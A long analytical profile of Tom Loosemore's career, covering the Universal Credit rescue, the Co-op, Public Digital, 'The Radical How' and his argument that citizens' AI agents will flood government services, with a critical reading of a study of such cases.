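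Loosemore became involved in January 2013, when he led a visit to Warrington by a team from the Major Projects Authority, which reviewed large government projects. Nicholas Timmins of the Institute for Government, a think tank, reports Loosemore's account in *From disaster to completion*, the fullest outside history of the programme (Timmins (2026)). The reviewers interviewed people one at a time and promised not to name them. Some interviewees burst into tears with relief. A young man from one of the suppliers begged the reviewers not to put the system online, calling it "a complete security disaster". David Pitchford, who ran the authority, confirmed that the visit had shown DWP's plans to be unachievable. He recommended a "radical assault" on the programme and, if that failed, considering whether to shut it down (Timmins (2016)).

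The auditors reached much the same view. DWP had no detailed plan of how the benefit would work, and in 2012 it had failed to carry out fully two-thirds of the recommendations from its own auditors and the Major Projects Authority. Staff reported good news and kept quiet about risks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the management "extraordinarily poor", as O'Malley, in *Universal Credit is a model for how to do government right*, recalls. It also found that DWP had given the press misleading interviews and had denied problems with the IT as late as July 2013, according to Collins, in *Did DWP mislead MPs and media over Universal Credit?*

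Loosemore told MPs that the programme had spent "£450-odd million" by the time he helped to stop it. The audited figure is £425 million up to April 2013, made up of £415 million of investment and about £10 million of running costs. IT accounted for £303 million. Loosemore was speaking five years later and probably misremembered, since his own firm gives the figure as £425 million.

Only some of that money was wasted. DWP first identified £34 million of IT to write off, and the National Audit Office later put the figure in the final accounts at £40.1 million, out of assets worth £196.1 million. By late 2014 the total written off or written down was about £130 million, but this included software whose value DWP had reduced only because it would be in use for less time than planned.

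Loosemore said the money had delivered "frankly, not very much". But in January 2013 the consultancy Capgemini rated the quality of the components as high, though it found the system hard to extend. PwC later also judged the work to be good, according to Holyrood's *Unrealistic timetabling led to the initial failure of Universal Credit*. Both views can be right, since DWP could have bought well-made parts without knowing how they would fit together.

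### Fifteen people in another building

Ministers and senior officials paused the programme in February 2013, and Pitchford ran it for the next 13 weeks with staff from DWP, the Cabinet Office and GDS. They wrote the missing plan and made 99 recommendations, including one to replace "digital by default" with "digital as appropriate". Meanwhile, DWP opened a small pilot of the original system in Ashton-under-Lyne on 29 April. It accepted only the simplest claims, from single, childless, unemployed people who were fit for work, and staff had to calculate claimants' income by hand.

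In May a group of ministers asked GDS to start on a new digital version, and a team was working on it by June, according to the government's progress page, *Exemplar 14* (2013). Public Digital's *Universal Credit (2013-2016)* describes a team of no more than 15, in a different building from the 1,500 people on the main programme. Policy, operations and technology staff shared a room, and the team had one leader each from policy, product and operations. Most of the team were public servants, and the rest came from suppliers.

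This multidisciplinary team also had quick access to ministers. Loosemore told MPs that Lord Freud, the welfare reform minister, visited every week, and that Iain Duncan Smith, the secretary of state, came too. The team would show the minister the evidence and he would change the policy "there and then". Loosemore admitted that the minister "did not have much choice at the time", and did not say which policies changed.

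Public Digital also stresses Duncan Smith's instructions. He asked the team to help more people find work while protecting those who could not, instead of simply telling it to deliver Universal Credit. This gave the team more freedom over how the service worked, but the team could hardly have designed a different benefit, because Parliament had already passed the law and the detailed regulations.

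By October 2013 the team had a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that the approach could work. The progress page describes this as a delivered "digital strategic solution", which overstates it, since nobody was receiving money through it.

### Who rescued it

The argument over what to do next came to a head in November. Maude wanted to scrap the original system and keep only the new one. DWP wanted a "twin-track" approach, slowly expanding the original while building its replacement, and won. GDS then withdrew, and DWP took over the digital version.

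The press treated this as a defeat. Payne wrote in the *Spectator* article *Universal Credit is turning into an IT project disaster* that GDS had been "pushed aside" after six months, and quoted a *Times* columnist as saying that the bowler hats had seen off the hoodies. Freud later described the GDS team as "messianic" about its approach. He thought the team was right about the part that claimants saw, but "very naïve" about connecting it to DWP's old computer systems. Howard Shiplee, who ran the programme from May 2013, wanted to combine GDS's work with what the suppliers had built, but told Timmins that "entrenched attitudes" on the project made this impossible.

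Loosemore told MPs that GDS was "always there only to help", but that he wished it could have stayed longer before the handover. Many of his team stayed on by going to work for DWP.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2013 | Plan for the reset | Pitchford, with staff from DWP, the Cabinet Office and GDS |
| June to October 2013 | Proof of concept | GDS and DWP |
| From late 2013 | In-house team and working service | DWP, with some former GDS staff |
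| From November 2014 | Trial in Sutton | DWP |
| May 2016 to end of 2018 | New service in every Jobcentre, for new claims | DWP |
| 2019 to 2026 | Transfer of people on the old benefits | DWP |

The Sutton trial was the first real use of what DWP called *test and learn*, which meant trying the service on a small group, finding out what failed, and expanding it in steps. Public Digital says the trial began with 100 claimants in one postcode area. Timmins reports that it started with 24, all with the simplest possible cases, and that more than 100 people watched over them and the technology. The group may have grown to 100 a little later.

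Even a group that small exposed problems within weeks, such as how to show claimants their payments and what counted as a couple. The team also tried things out before writing software. Its first version of the agreement that sets out what a claimant must do to find work was sticky notes on a sheet of paper, so that Jobcentre staff could change the wording on the spot if someone did not understand it.

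The new service took three years to reach the first quarter of Jobcentres, then reached the rest in nine months of 2018.

In the Government Digital Service's *Stuff that matters, done the right way* (2015), Loosemore gave DWP's team the credit. He listed 16 things it did well, including growing slowly from one team to six and using what it learned from claimants to challenge policy. He also praised its members for being open with each other. One reader replied that everyone else took "openness" to mean telling the public, which was a fair complaint given how much DWP had hidden.

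GDS deserves credit for showing DWP another way to work when the programme was close to collapse, and DWP kept the method after GDS left. But GDS's main contribution was a prototype made in a few months. DWP did the next 12 years of work, most of it under Neil Couling, who ran the programme for a decade after it had gone through five leaders in little more than three years. The twin-track approach that Maude opposed also helped. Timmins found that running the original system taught DWP a lot about how claimants behaved, which was useful to the people building the new one.

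### The wait for money

New Universal Credit claimants originally had to wait six weeks for their first payment. In 2017 Citizens Advice reported that waits of 10 or 12 weeks were not unusual. Rent arrears rose, some tenants faced eviction, and food banks said demand went up wherever the benefit was introduced. The government cut the planned wait to five weeks that November and offered larger advances, which claimants had to repay.

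The National Audit Office found in 2018 that four in ten people on the new digital service were having financial difficulties, though it did not compare them with people on the old benefits. Citizen's Income quotes the office as seeing "no practical alternative" to continuing, and as criticising DWP for refusing to accept that Universal Credit had caused hardship.

Loosemore told MPs that year that the policy still had "potentially catastrophic" problems, including the waiting period, but that people could no longer blame the system. He was right that software developers had not chosen the wait, but late payments also left people without money. In 2017, when both systems were running, DWP paid a quarter of new claims late, by four weeks on average, according to O'Malley. Loosemore's 2015 post had insisted that code, training and policy were "all one service", so it is hard to claim success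 for the whole service and then blame its failures on the policy.

The system did much better in the pandemic. Nearly a million people claimed in the first fortnight of lockdown. The website slowed at times but never crashed. Timmins is sure that the old benefits, which depended on open Jobcentres, could not have coped.

In March 2026 Timmins reported that Universal Credit went to about 8 million households and that the last people on the old benefits would transfer later in the year, almost nine years late. About 87% of claimants were satisfied, roughly the same as under the old system. Universal Credit is much cheaper to administer, but claimants still wait five weeks for their first payment, and in August 2025 DWP was deducting debt repayments from 45% of claimants' payments. Modelling by the Institute for Fiscal Studies suggests that nearly half of households gain from the change and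 nearly a third lose.

### Government as a platform

While working on individual services, GDS also promoted *government as a platform*, the idea that departments should share data registers and technical components instead of each building its own. The American publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed the idea in 2009 and visited GDS a week after the digital strategy came out.

Loosemore explained the platform idea in Computing's *Digital bogged down by bureaucracy*, an interview he gave after leaving GDS. The tax office, Companies House and local councils all keep records of businesses, but they identify the same company in different ways and do not trust each other's data. On a platform, one of them would keep the official register and the rest would look companies up in it. Businesses could also build services on that data. Departments would share software in the same way, using one system for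 taking payments instead of hundreds.

Universal Credit already does some of this. It gets earnings figures from the tax office, which collects them from employers, so most employees do not have to send in payslips.

The difficulty is deciding who gives up control. Loosemore said that either Companies House or the tax office could hold the official record of a company, but "it can't be both". The other would have to rely on that body's data to do its job. He thought change on this scale took "a war or a space race". In 2018 he told MPs that many departments were refusing to use GOV.UK Pay, GDS's shared payment system. He estimated that the system could save hundreds of millions of pounds or even billions over time, but he could not remember the business case.

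### Leaving GDS

Bracken left for the Co-operative Group in 2015, and Loosemore soon followed. He told Computing that his successors were doing "really brilliant stuff" but that change was not happening fast enough for him to stay. He blamed the civil service for protecting itself and said ministers had too little political capital to force change.

By 2018 his explanation was different. He told the committee that an organisation needs disruptive leaders at the start and more supportive ones later, and that "we knew when to leave". He said the 2015 election had been the right moment to hand over to Stephen Foreshew-Cain, who wanted GDS to help departments more and disrupt them less.

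The two explanations are compatible, since someone who enjoys disruption may well find the next stage slow. But the first is probably closer to how he felt, because he gave it within months of leaving, while the second makes the departure sound more planned. Bracken and John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, may also have disagreed about what GDS should be doing, according to a report in The Register quoted by a reader commenting on Loosemore's 2015 post.

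Foreshew-Cain lasted about a year, and Loosemore told the MPs that GDS had since lost its power. Someone had told him that departments now treated GDS's spend control staff "just like birdwatchers", who turned up and watched. He accused the civil service's leadership of deliberately weakening the centre to protect departments' independence, and believed that permanent secretaries had vetoed the appointment of a chief data officer. He wanted spend control restored immediately and the Treasury to fund permanent teams instead of large one-off projects.

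Loosemore had inside knowledge, but he was also defending his own record, and his firm, as he told the committee, helped governments set up units like GDS. The birdwatchers remark was second-hand, and he offered no figures for how often GDS still blocked spending. The only other witness that day was Dafydd Vaughan, a former GDS colleague, and nobody from the government was there to answer them. Vaughan agreed with Loosemore so often that one MP complained it made the conversation less interesting.

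## The Co-op, Public Digital and advice on AI in government

Bracken became chief digital officer of the Co-operative Group in the summer of 2015, and several GDS colleagues followed him. The group runs food shops, funeral homes and other businesses across Britain and is owned by its members, who are mostly its customers. In October, Bracken (2015) introduced Loosemore in *Digital Talent* as "Digital Services Director", with the job of creating a digital services unit at the centre of the group.

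Loosemore's GOV.UK biography gives his title as "Group Director of Digital Services" and the dates as 2015 to 2018. The two titles probably refer to the same job. Public Digital credits him with leading the group's "wholesale digital transformation", which is too generous because Bracken had overall charge of digital until he left in 2017. Loosemore ran the unit that built services, while Russell Davies ran digital strategy and Terrett ran design.

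Loosemore supplied some of the language. In *what we mean when we say digital*, Bracken (2016) defined "digital" as applying the culture, working practices and technology of the internet era to meet people's raised expectations. The definition was followed by the question "Did you steal this from Tom Loosemore?" and the answer "Tom works for us."

### Funerals, wills and membership

Funeralcare, the group's funeral business, was the largest in the country and arranged 90,000 funerals a year, according to Pipes (2016) in *Helping Funeralcare rethink how we deliver our at-need funeral service*. Its staff spent a lot of time on paperwork. A multidisciplinary team worked with people from the funeral trade on a service that would give staff more time for bereaved families (Branigan, 2016, *Funeralcare team welcomes a new user researcher*). The service was mainly for the Co-op's own employees to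 use.

By May 2016 the team had alpha versions of the funeral and wills services to show the elected Members' Council. The funeral service went to staff in Bolton first and reached Edinburgh in March 2017. Bracken's *700k new members, helping Food colleagues and an upcoming Funeralcare event* (2017) also reports that his team had handed the wills service back to the wills business, which was doing more of its work online. Loosemore's unit shares credit for the funeral service with at least one supplier. Equal Experts' *Co-op Funeralcare put the focus on people* (2021) describes how Funeralcare asked the software firm to create a system to support the whole business.

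Most of the published results concern the Co-op's membership scheme. In his farewell, *I'm moving on*, Bracken (2017) counted more than 4.5 million active members and over £9 million given to local causes since the group relaunched the scheme the year before. He listed the funeral and wills services among the team's launches but gave no figures for them. The membership numbers are little evidence of Loosemore's effect, because another manager was already leading the scheme's technology when he arrived, and staff across the group promoted it. Neither Bracken's farewell nor his March update gives the number of hours the funeral service saved a funeral director, which would settle whether it worked.

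Loosemore would say little about the job in his interview with Computing, but he explained why he liked working for a company owned by its customers. He argued that a company with outside shareholders always faces a conflict between using customers' data to make money for those shareholders and using it to serve the customers, whereas in a co-operative the owners and customers are the same people. This is a good argument about who gets the profit, but it is weaker on who controls the data. One member among millions has little say over how the group uses shopping records, and its managers still need to sell groceries.

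### Public Digital

In December 2015, soon after Loosemore joined the Co-op, he, Bracken, Davies and Terrett launched Public Digital, a consultancy for governments. All four were working part-time at the Co-op, according to Marrs (2015), in *Ex-GDS boss Mike Bracken sets up global digital government consultancy*. The firm was already talking to five governments, including those of the United States and Australia, but had signed nothing. Bracken stressed in an interview with Ross (2015), in *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*, that it would advise governments rather than build services for them. "We're not delivering government services, mercifully!" he said. The firm also would not work in the UK.

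Loosemore held both jobs at once for at least two years. Bracken had planned to give the Co-op three days a week but found that it took more. When he left for Public Digital and other posts, Retail Week noted that he had brought in "a sizeable chunk" of the group's senior digital team. A reader of his farewell post, who knew other co-operatives where good people stayed for years, asked whether this one hired more short-termers. The question was reasonable, since the team had arrived together and its leaders already owned another business.

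In 2020 the founders sold part of Public Digital to kyu, a collection of creative firms backed by the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY. *Digital consultancy Public Digital joins Hakuhodo's kyu Collective* reports that the stake was 25%, which left the founders in control. According to Public Digital's own figures in *Media*, turnover grew by 25% in 2025 and permanent staff rose from 83 to 111.

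Public Digital no longer stays out of the UK. Salivio (2026) reported in *Public Digital promotes Lauren Kahn & Gurpreet Sehmi* that the firm's central government and "global impact" practices together brought in more than 60% of its revenue in 2025, with clients including the tax office, the Cabinet Office and the Gates Foundation. The firm sells advice on strategy, coaching for senior managers, and help with building teams and services. On the Digital Marketplace, the catalogue of technology suppliers that the government set up in GDS's early years, it offers to review and merge an organisation's websites, and cites the launch of GOV.UK as experience.

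Loosemore advises senior executives. Public Digital says he has worked with organisations including the NHS, the bank HSBC and the insurer Phoenix Group, and that he helped the government of California and football's Premier League respond to the pandemic. It does not describe his work for any of them. He has also been a non-executive director of the UK Hydrographic Office, the government body that produces nautical charts, though his GOV.UK biography gives no dates.

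The firm's basic advice is a list of twelve "internet-era ways of working", published in 2018 and reproduced in *What are 'internet-era ways of working'?* "Make things open; it makes things better" comes from GDS's design principles, and starting small recalls the fifteen principles Loosemore wrote at the BBC. Unlike the BBC principles, which were mostly about websites, the list is mostly about the organisations behind them.

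Two of the twelve matter most for his later arguments. "Test your riskiest assumptions with actual users" means starting with whatever could make the whole idea fail. If a service depends on people agreeing to share their bank records, the team should find out whether they will before it designs anything else. "Fund product teams, not projects" concerns what happens after launch, when a project's money runs out and its staff leave just as large numbers of users first arrive and reveal its faults.

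Loosemore, Bracken, Terrett and Andrew Greenway, another former GDS official, also published a book that year, *Digital Transformation at Scale: Why the Strategy Is Delivery*. The subtitle was a GDS slogan, meaning that a team wins more arguments with a working service than with a plan. Bracken had announced the book in 2017 under a title about redesigning public services. The final title was broader, which suited a firm that by then advised conglomerates as well as governments.

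### The Radical How

Greenway and Loosemore made the argument most fully in *The Radical How*, a paper commissioned by the innovation charity Nesta and published before the 2024 general election. They blamed many of the government's failures on the *programme*, its standard way of making a large change. In their account, politicians set a goal, officials write a policy, suppliers build the technology, and the public gets the result years later. The government therefore makes its biggest commitments at the start, when everyone knows least.

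Their example of failure is the Green Deal, a scheme to get householders to pay for energy-saving improvements. Officials began work three years before the 2013 launch, but they relied on a survey instead of trying the finance plan on real customers, and the survey was not encouraging. Householders did not think the improvements were worth paying for, and the scheme cost taxpayers £240 million. Greenway and Loosemore blamed the process, which gave officials few chances to find out cheaply that they had guessed wrong, rather than the officials themselves.

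They also cited the government's own ratings of its 244 major programmes, which had a combined lifetime cost of £805 billion. Only 26 were green, 23 were red and 195 were amber. They took amber to mean that nobody knew whether a programme would succeed, which overstates the uncertainty, because the rating meant that success looked feasible but managers had significant problems to deal with.

They proposed using test and learn instead, the method DWP had used to rebuild Universal Credit, and showed how it might work for replacing gas boilers. A minister would set an outcome, such as replacing a certain number of boilers by 2030, and a team of 12 to 15 people, including some who had installed heat pumps, would decide how to achieve it. In its first 100 days the team would fit a few heat pumps, try different subsidies, and see what went wrong. If the idea worked, more teams would join over the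 next two years to work on problems such as training enough installers. If not, the government could stop before spending much.

Here each experiment tests one assumption and the experiments never stop, whereas an ordinary pilot tests a complete solution and then ends.

Greenway and Loosemore thought the way government approves spending discouraged all this. A business case takes months to write whether it is for £1 million or £100 million, so officials may as well ask for the larger sum. They wanted the Treasury to pay for teams in small instalments, with checks in proportion to the money at risk. They also wanted departments to publish live data on progress, and select committees to praise good work as well as investigate bad.

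They acknowledged that test and learn may produce more mistakes, though smaller ones, and that it suits complicated changes in human behaviour better than motorways or submarines. They also acknowledged that parts of government had been using these ideas for a decade without much effect on the rest.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic would point out that Public Digital sells help with the methods that the paper tells the government to adopt. Public Digital's *The traps of Target Operating Models* identifies a similar conflict of interest in other consultancies, warning that firms selling plans for how an organisation should work have reasons to make them complicated and to sound too certain. In fairness, the paper advising the government also proposes a national college to train civil servants, and argues that it would pay for itself in saved consultancy fees.

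The evidence is a bigger weakness than the motive. The paper offers three main successes, all chosen by its authors: Universal Credit, which Loosemore had worked on; the replacement of European farm subsidies; and the pandemic's Test and Trace service. For the farm scheme, the evidence of success is largely that farmers noticed officials listening. For Test and Trace, it is that teams could set up an experiment in a day and get a minister's approval the same day. This evidence doesn't show whether the countryside improved or infections fell.

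Greenway and Loosemore also wrote that test and learn had generally happened in government only with "exceptional leaders, exceptional circumstances, or both". They meant this as a complaint, but it makes their case harder to prove, because exceptional leaders in a crisis might have done well with another method too. A fair test would need ordinary teams using test and learn on ordinary problems, and a count of how many failed.

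Test and learn also has the same weakness as the "many small bets" Loosemore recommended at the BBC, since somebody has to end the projects that fail. A permanent team has an incentive to keep testing. Live data would make failure harder to hide, but a minister would still have to act on the data.

The new Labour government adopted at least the language of test and learn. Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, announced in late 2024 that the approach would come into government, and Public Digital's *PD Newsletter #93* (2025) welcomed this. In January 2025 the government opened a new digital centre under the old GDS name, with renewed oversight of procurement and spend control, as Loosemore had urged. Public Digital said it had "supported" the launch, so its enthusiasm is that of a participant, but the newsletter also quoted the technologist Harry Metcalfe's remark that "we've definitely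 been here before".

That June, Janet Hughes, who had run the farm programme that *The Radical How* praised, became the Cabinet Office's director general for civil service reform. Her appointment is better evidence of influence than the speeches are, but it doesn't meet the paper's main demand that the Treasury change what it pays for.

Loosemore has since offered companies much the same advice. In an article for Tech Monitor, he argued that long-term plans have become one of the biggest risks an organisation can take. He recommended a "dynamic operating model" in which every team constantly adjusts what it does, and said the most important thing is how fast the organisation learns whether a change has worked. He wrote that this model lets organisations make changes "ten times faster, cheaper and more easily", but did not say where the figure came from.

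His example was again Universal Credit, which he called "near enough the only" welfare system in the world to keep working effectively when the pandemic hit. It did cope well, but he did not compare it with other countries' systems. The article also promises that nobody will have "business as usual" any more, which may appeal less to staff than to their managers.

### AI agents and the council tax

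Loosemore's earlier comments on AI were brief. In a June 2025 Bluesky post about Amsterdam's failed attempt to build a fair AI system for spotting welfare fraud, he was most struck by how badly humans judged the same risk. That October he shared a remark that AI can produce a million prototypes but getting feedback on them matters much more. This fits the test-and-learn approach, since learning is still slow even when AI makes building easier.

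In *Flood warning*, published in Computer Weekly in April 2026, Loosemore argued that governments were busy working out how to use AI themselves and had not thought enough about what would happen when citizens used it on them.

Many people who are entitled to something never get it, because applying is slow and confusing and they give up. Loosemore called this unfair but "politically convenient", since it keeps demand down without anyone having to change the law. He argued that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a person, will complete the form, write the best possible case and keep going after a refusal. Demand will therefore rise, perhaps within a couple of years, and some of it will be fraudulent but much of it legitimate.

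He tried this out on his own council tax. In England, the tax on a home depends on which of eight bands it is in, based on what it would have sold for in 1991. Loosemore asked OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, whether his band was fair compared with his neighbours'. It replied straight away that his was higher than all of theirs, and suggested next steps.

He stopped it there. He wrote that if he had let it continue, it would have looked up the neighbours' floor areas in the register of energy certificates, measured their extensions on official maps, downloaded past sale prices and counted bedrooms on property websites. It would then have written and submitted an appeal. All this would have taken one click and cost about 12p.

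The agent did only the first step, and the rest is Loosemore's prediction. The prediction is believable, since most of the information is public, but if his neighbours pay less, that does not show his own band is wrong, because theirs may be too low. An appeal can also lead officials to raise a band, so some people have a reason not to appeal even when it costs them nothing.

Loosemore expected governments to be tempted to make applying harder. He thought this would start an arms race that both the state and its citizens would lose, because AI agents would learn to get past each new obstacle. He thought ministers would instead have to clarify their rules, and perhaps tighten them, so that more applications had an obvious answer. He admitted that this would remove the grey areas in policy, where officials can make exceptions for people whose cases the rules did not foresee, and said "that'll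 be a loss".

Earlier that year, Public Digital's *PD Newsletter #104* (2026) had reported his more cautious view that it would be some time before agents were secure enough for most people to use, and that governments should spend that time deciding how to respond.

### Eighty-four cases

Loosemore took the term for this, "agentic flooding", from Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin. He also cited Schmitz's data showing that benefit appeals had risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. But appeals can rise for many reasons, including more claims or refusals.

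Schmitz's full study, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), came out that August, written with a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and another at the Cooperative AI Foundation. They used AI models to search for surges in demand for government services in 12 countries, and Schmitz checked the results. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, demand had changed in a way that fitted, and an official or other reputable source had blamed AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three criteria, in 11 of the countries.

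Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters in the German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. People in Brazil used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. The British cases include small claims in the courts and consultations on local planning.

Together the cases make it likely that something is happening, since officials blamed AI in 58 of them and are unlikely all to have made the same mistake. But the study cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. The search looked only for surges, so it did not measure how many services had none. Officials may also miss cases, because a well-completed online form looks the same whether a person or AI filled it in.

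The study also supports less of Loosemore's forecast than its title suggests. Its definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web, and in 87% of cases people had used AI to write text. They mostly did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, which is what Loosemore predicted.

Schmitz and colleagues disagree with Loosemore most about obstacles. Governments had added some in 14 of the 84 cases. Japan, for instance, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure the results, but they judged from earlier surges that fees, limits and similar measures would probably stop most flooding. They object that these measures deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, and Loosemore would agree. Some measures will also become less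 effective, as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots already have. A limit on applications per person, enforced through a digital identity, should stay effective for longer.

The study's closest case to Loosemore's council tax example, and among its more serious, comes from the Netherlands, where property owners can object to the official valuation of their homes. Firms had been submitting objections for owners and collecting fees, and the government changed the law to stop them doing so for certain requests. Owners could still object for themselves, so a government can reduce demand without starting the arms race Loosemore feared. The same reform would do less to limit objections from owners whose own agents charge 12p.

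Loosemore's argument about money is better supported. Schmitz and colleagues point out that DWP bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past, so it already allows for some entitled people not applying. If agents find those people, the government will have to pay more or offer less, however well it runs the service.

For council tax, the government could do the agent's work first. It holds the maps, sale prices and energy certificates, so it could compare every home with its neighbours and correct the bands without waiting for appeals. Schmitz and colleagues favour this kind of redesign but warn that it can take years and often needs new laws. Correcting the bands would also raise some people's bills, which may help explain why England still taxes homes on their 1991 values.
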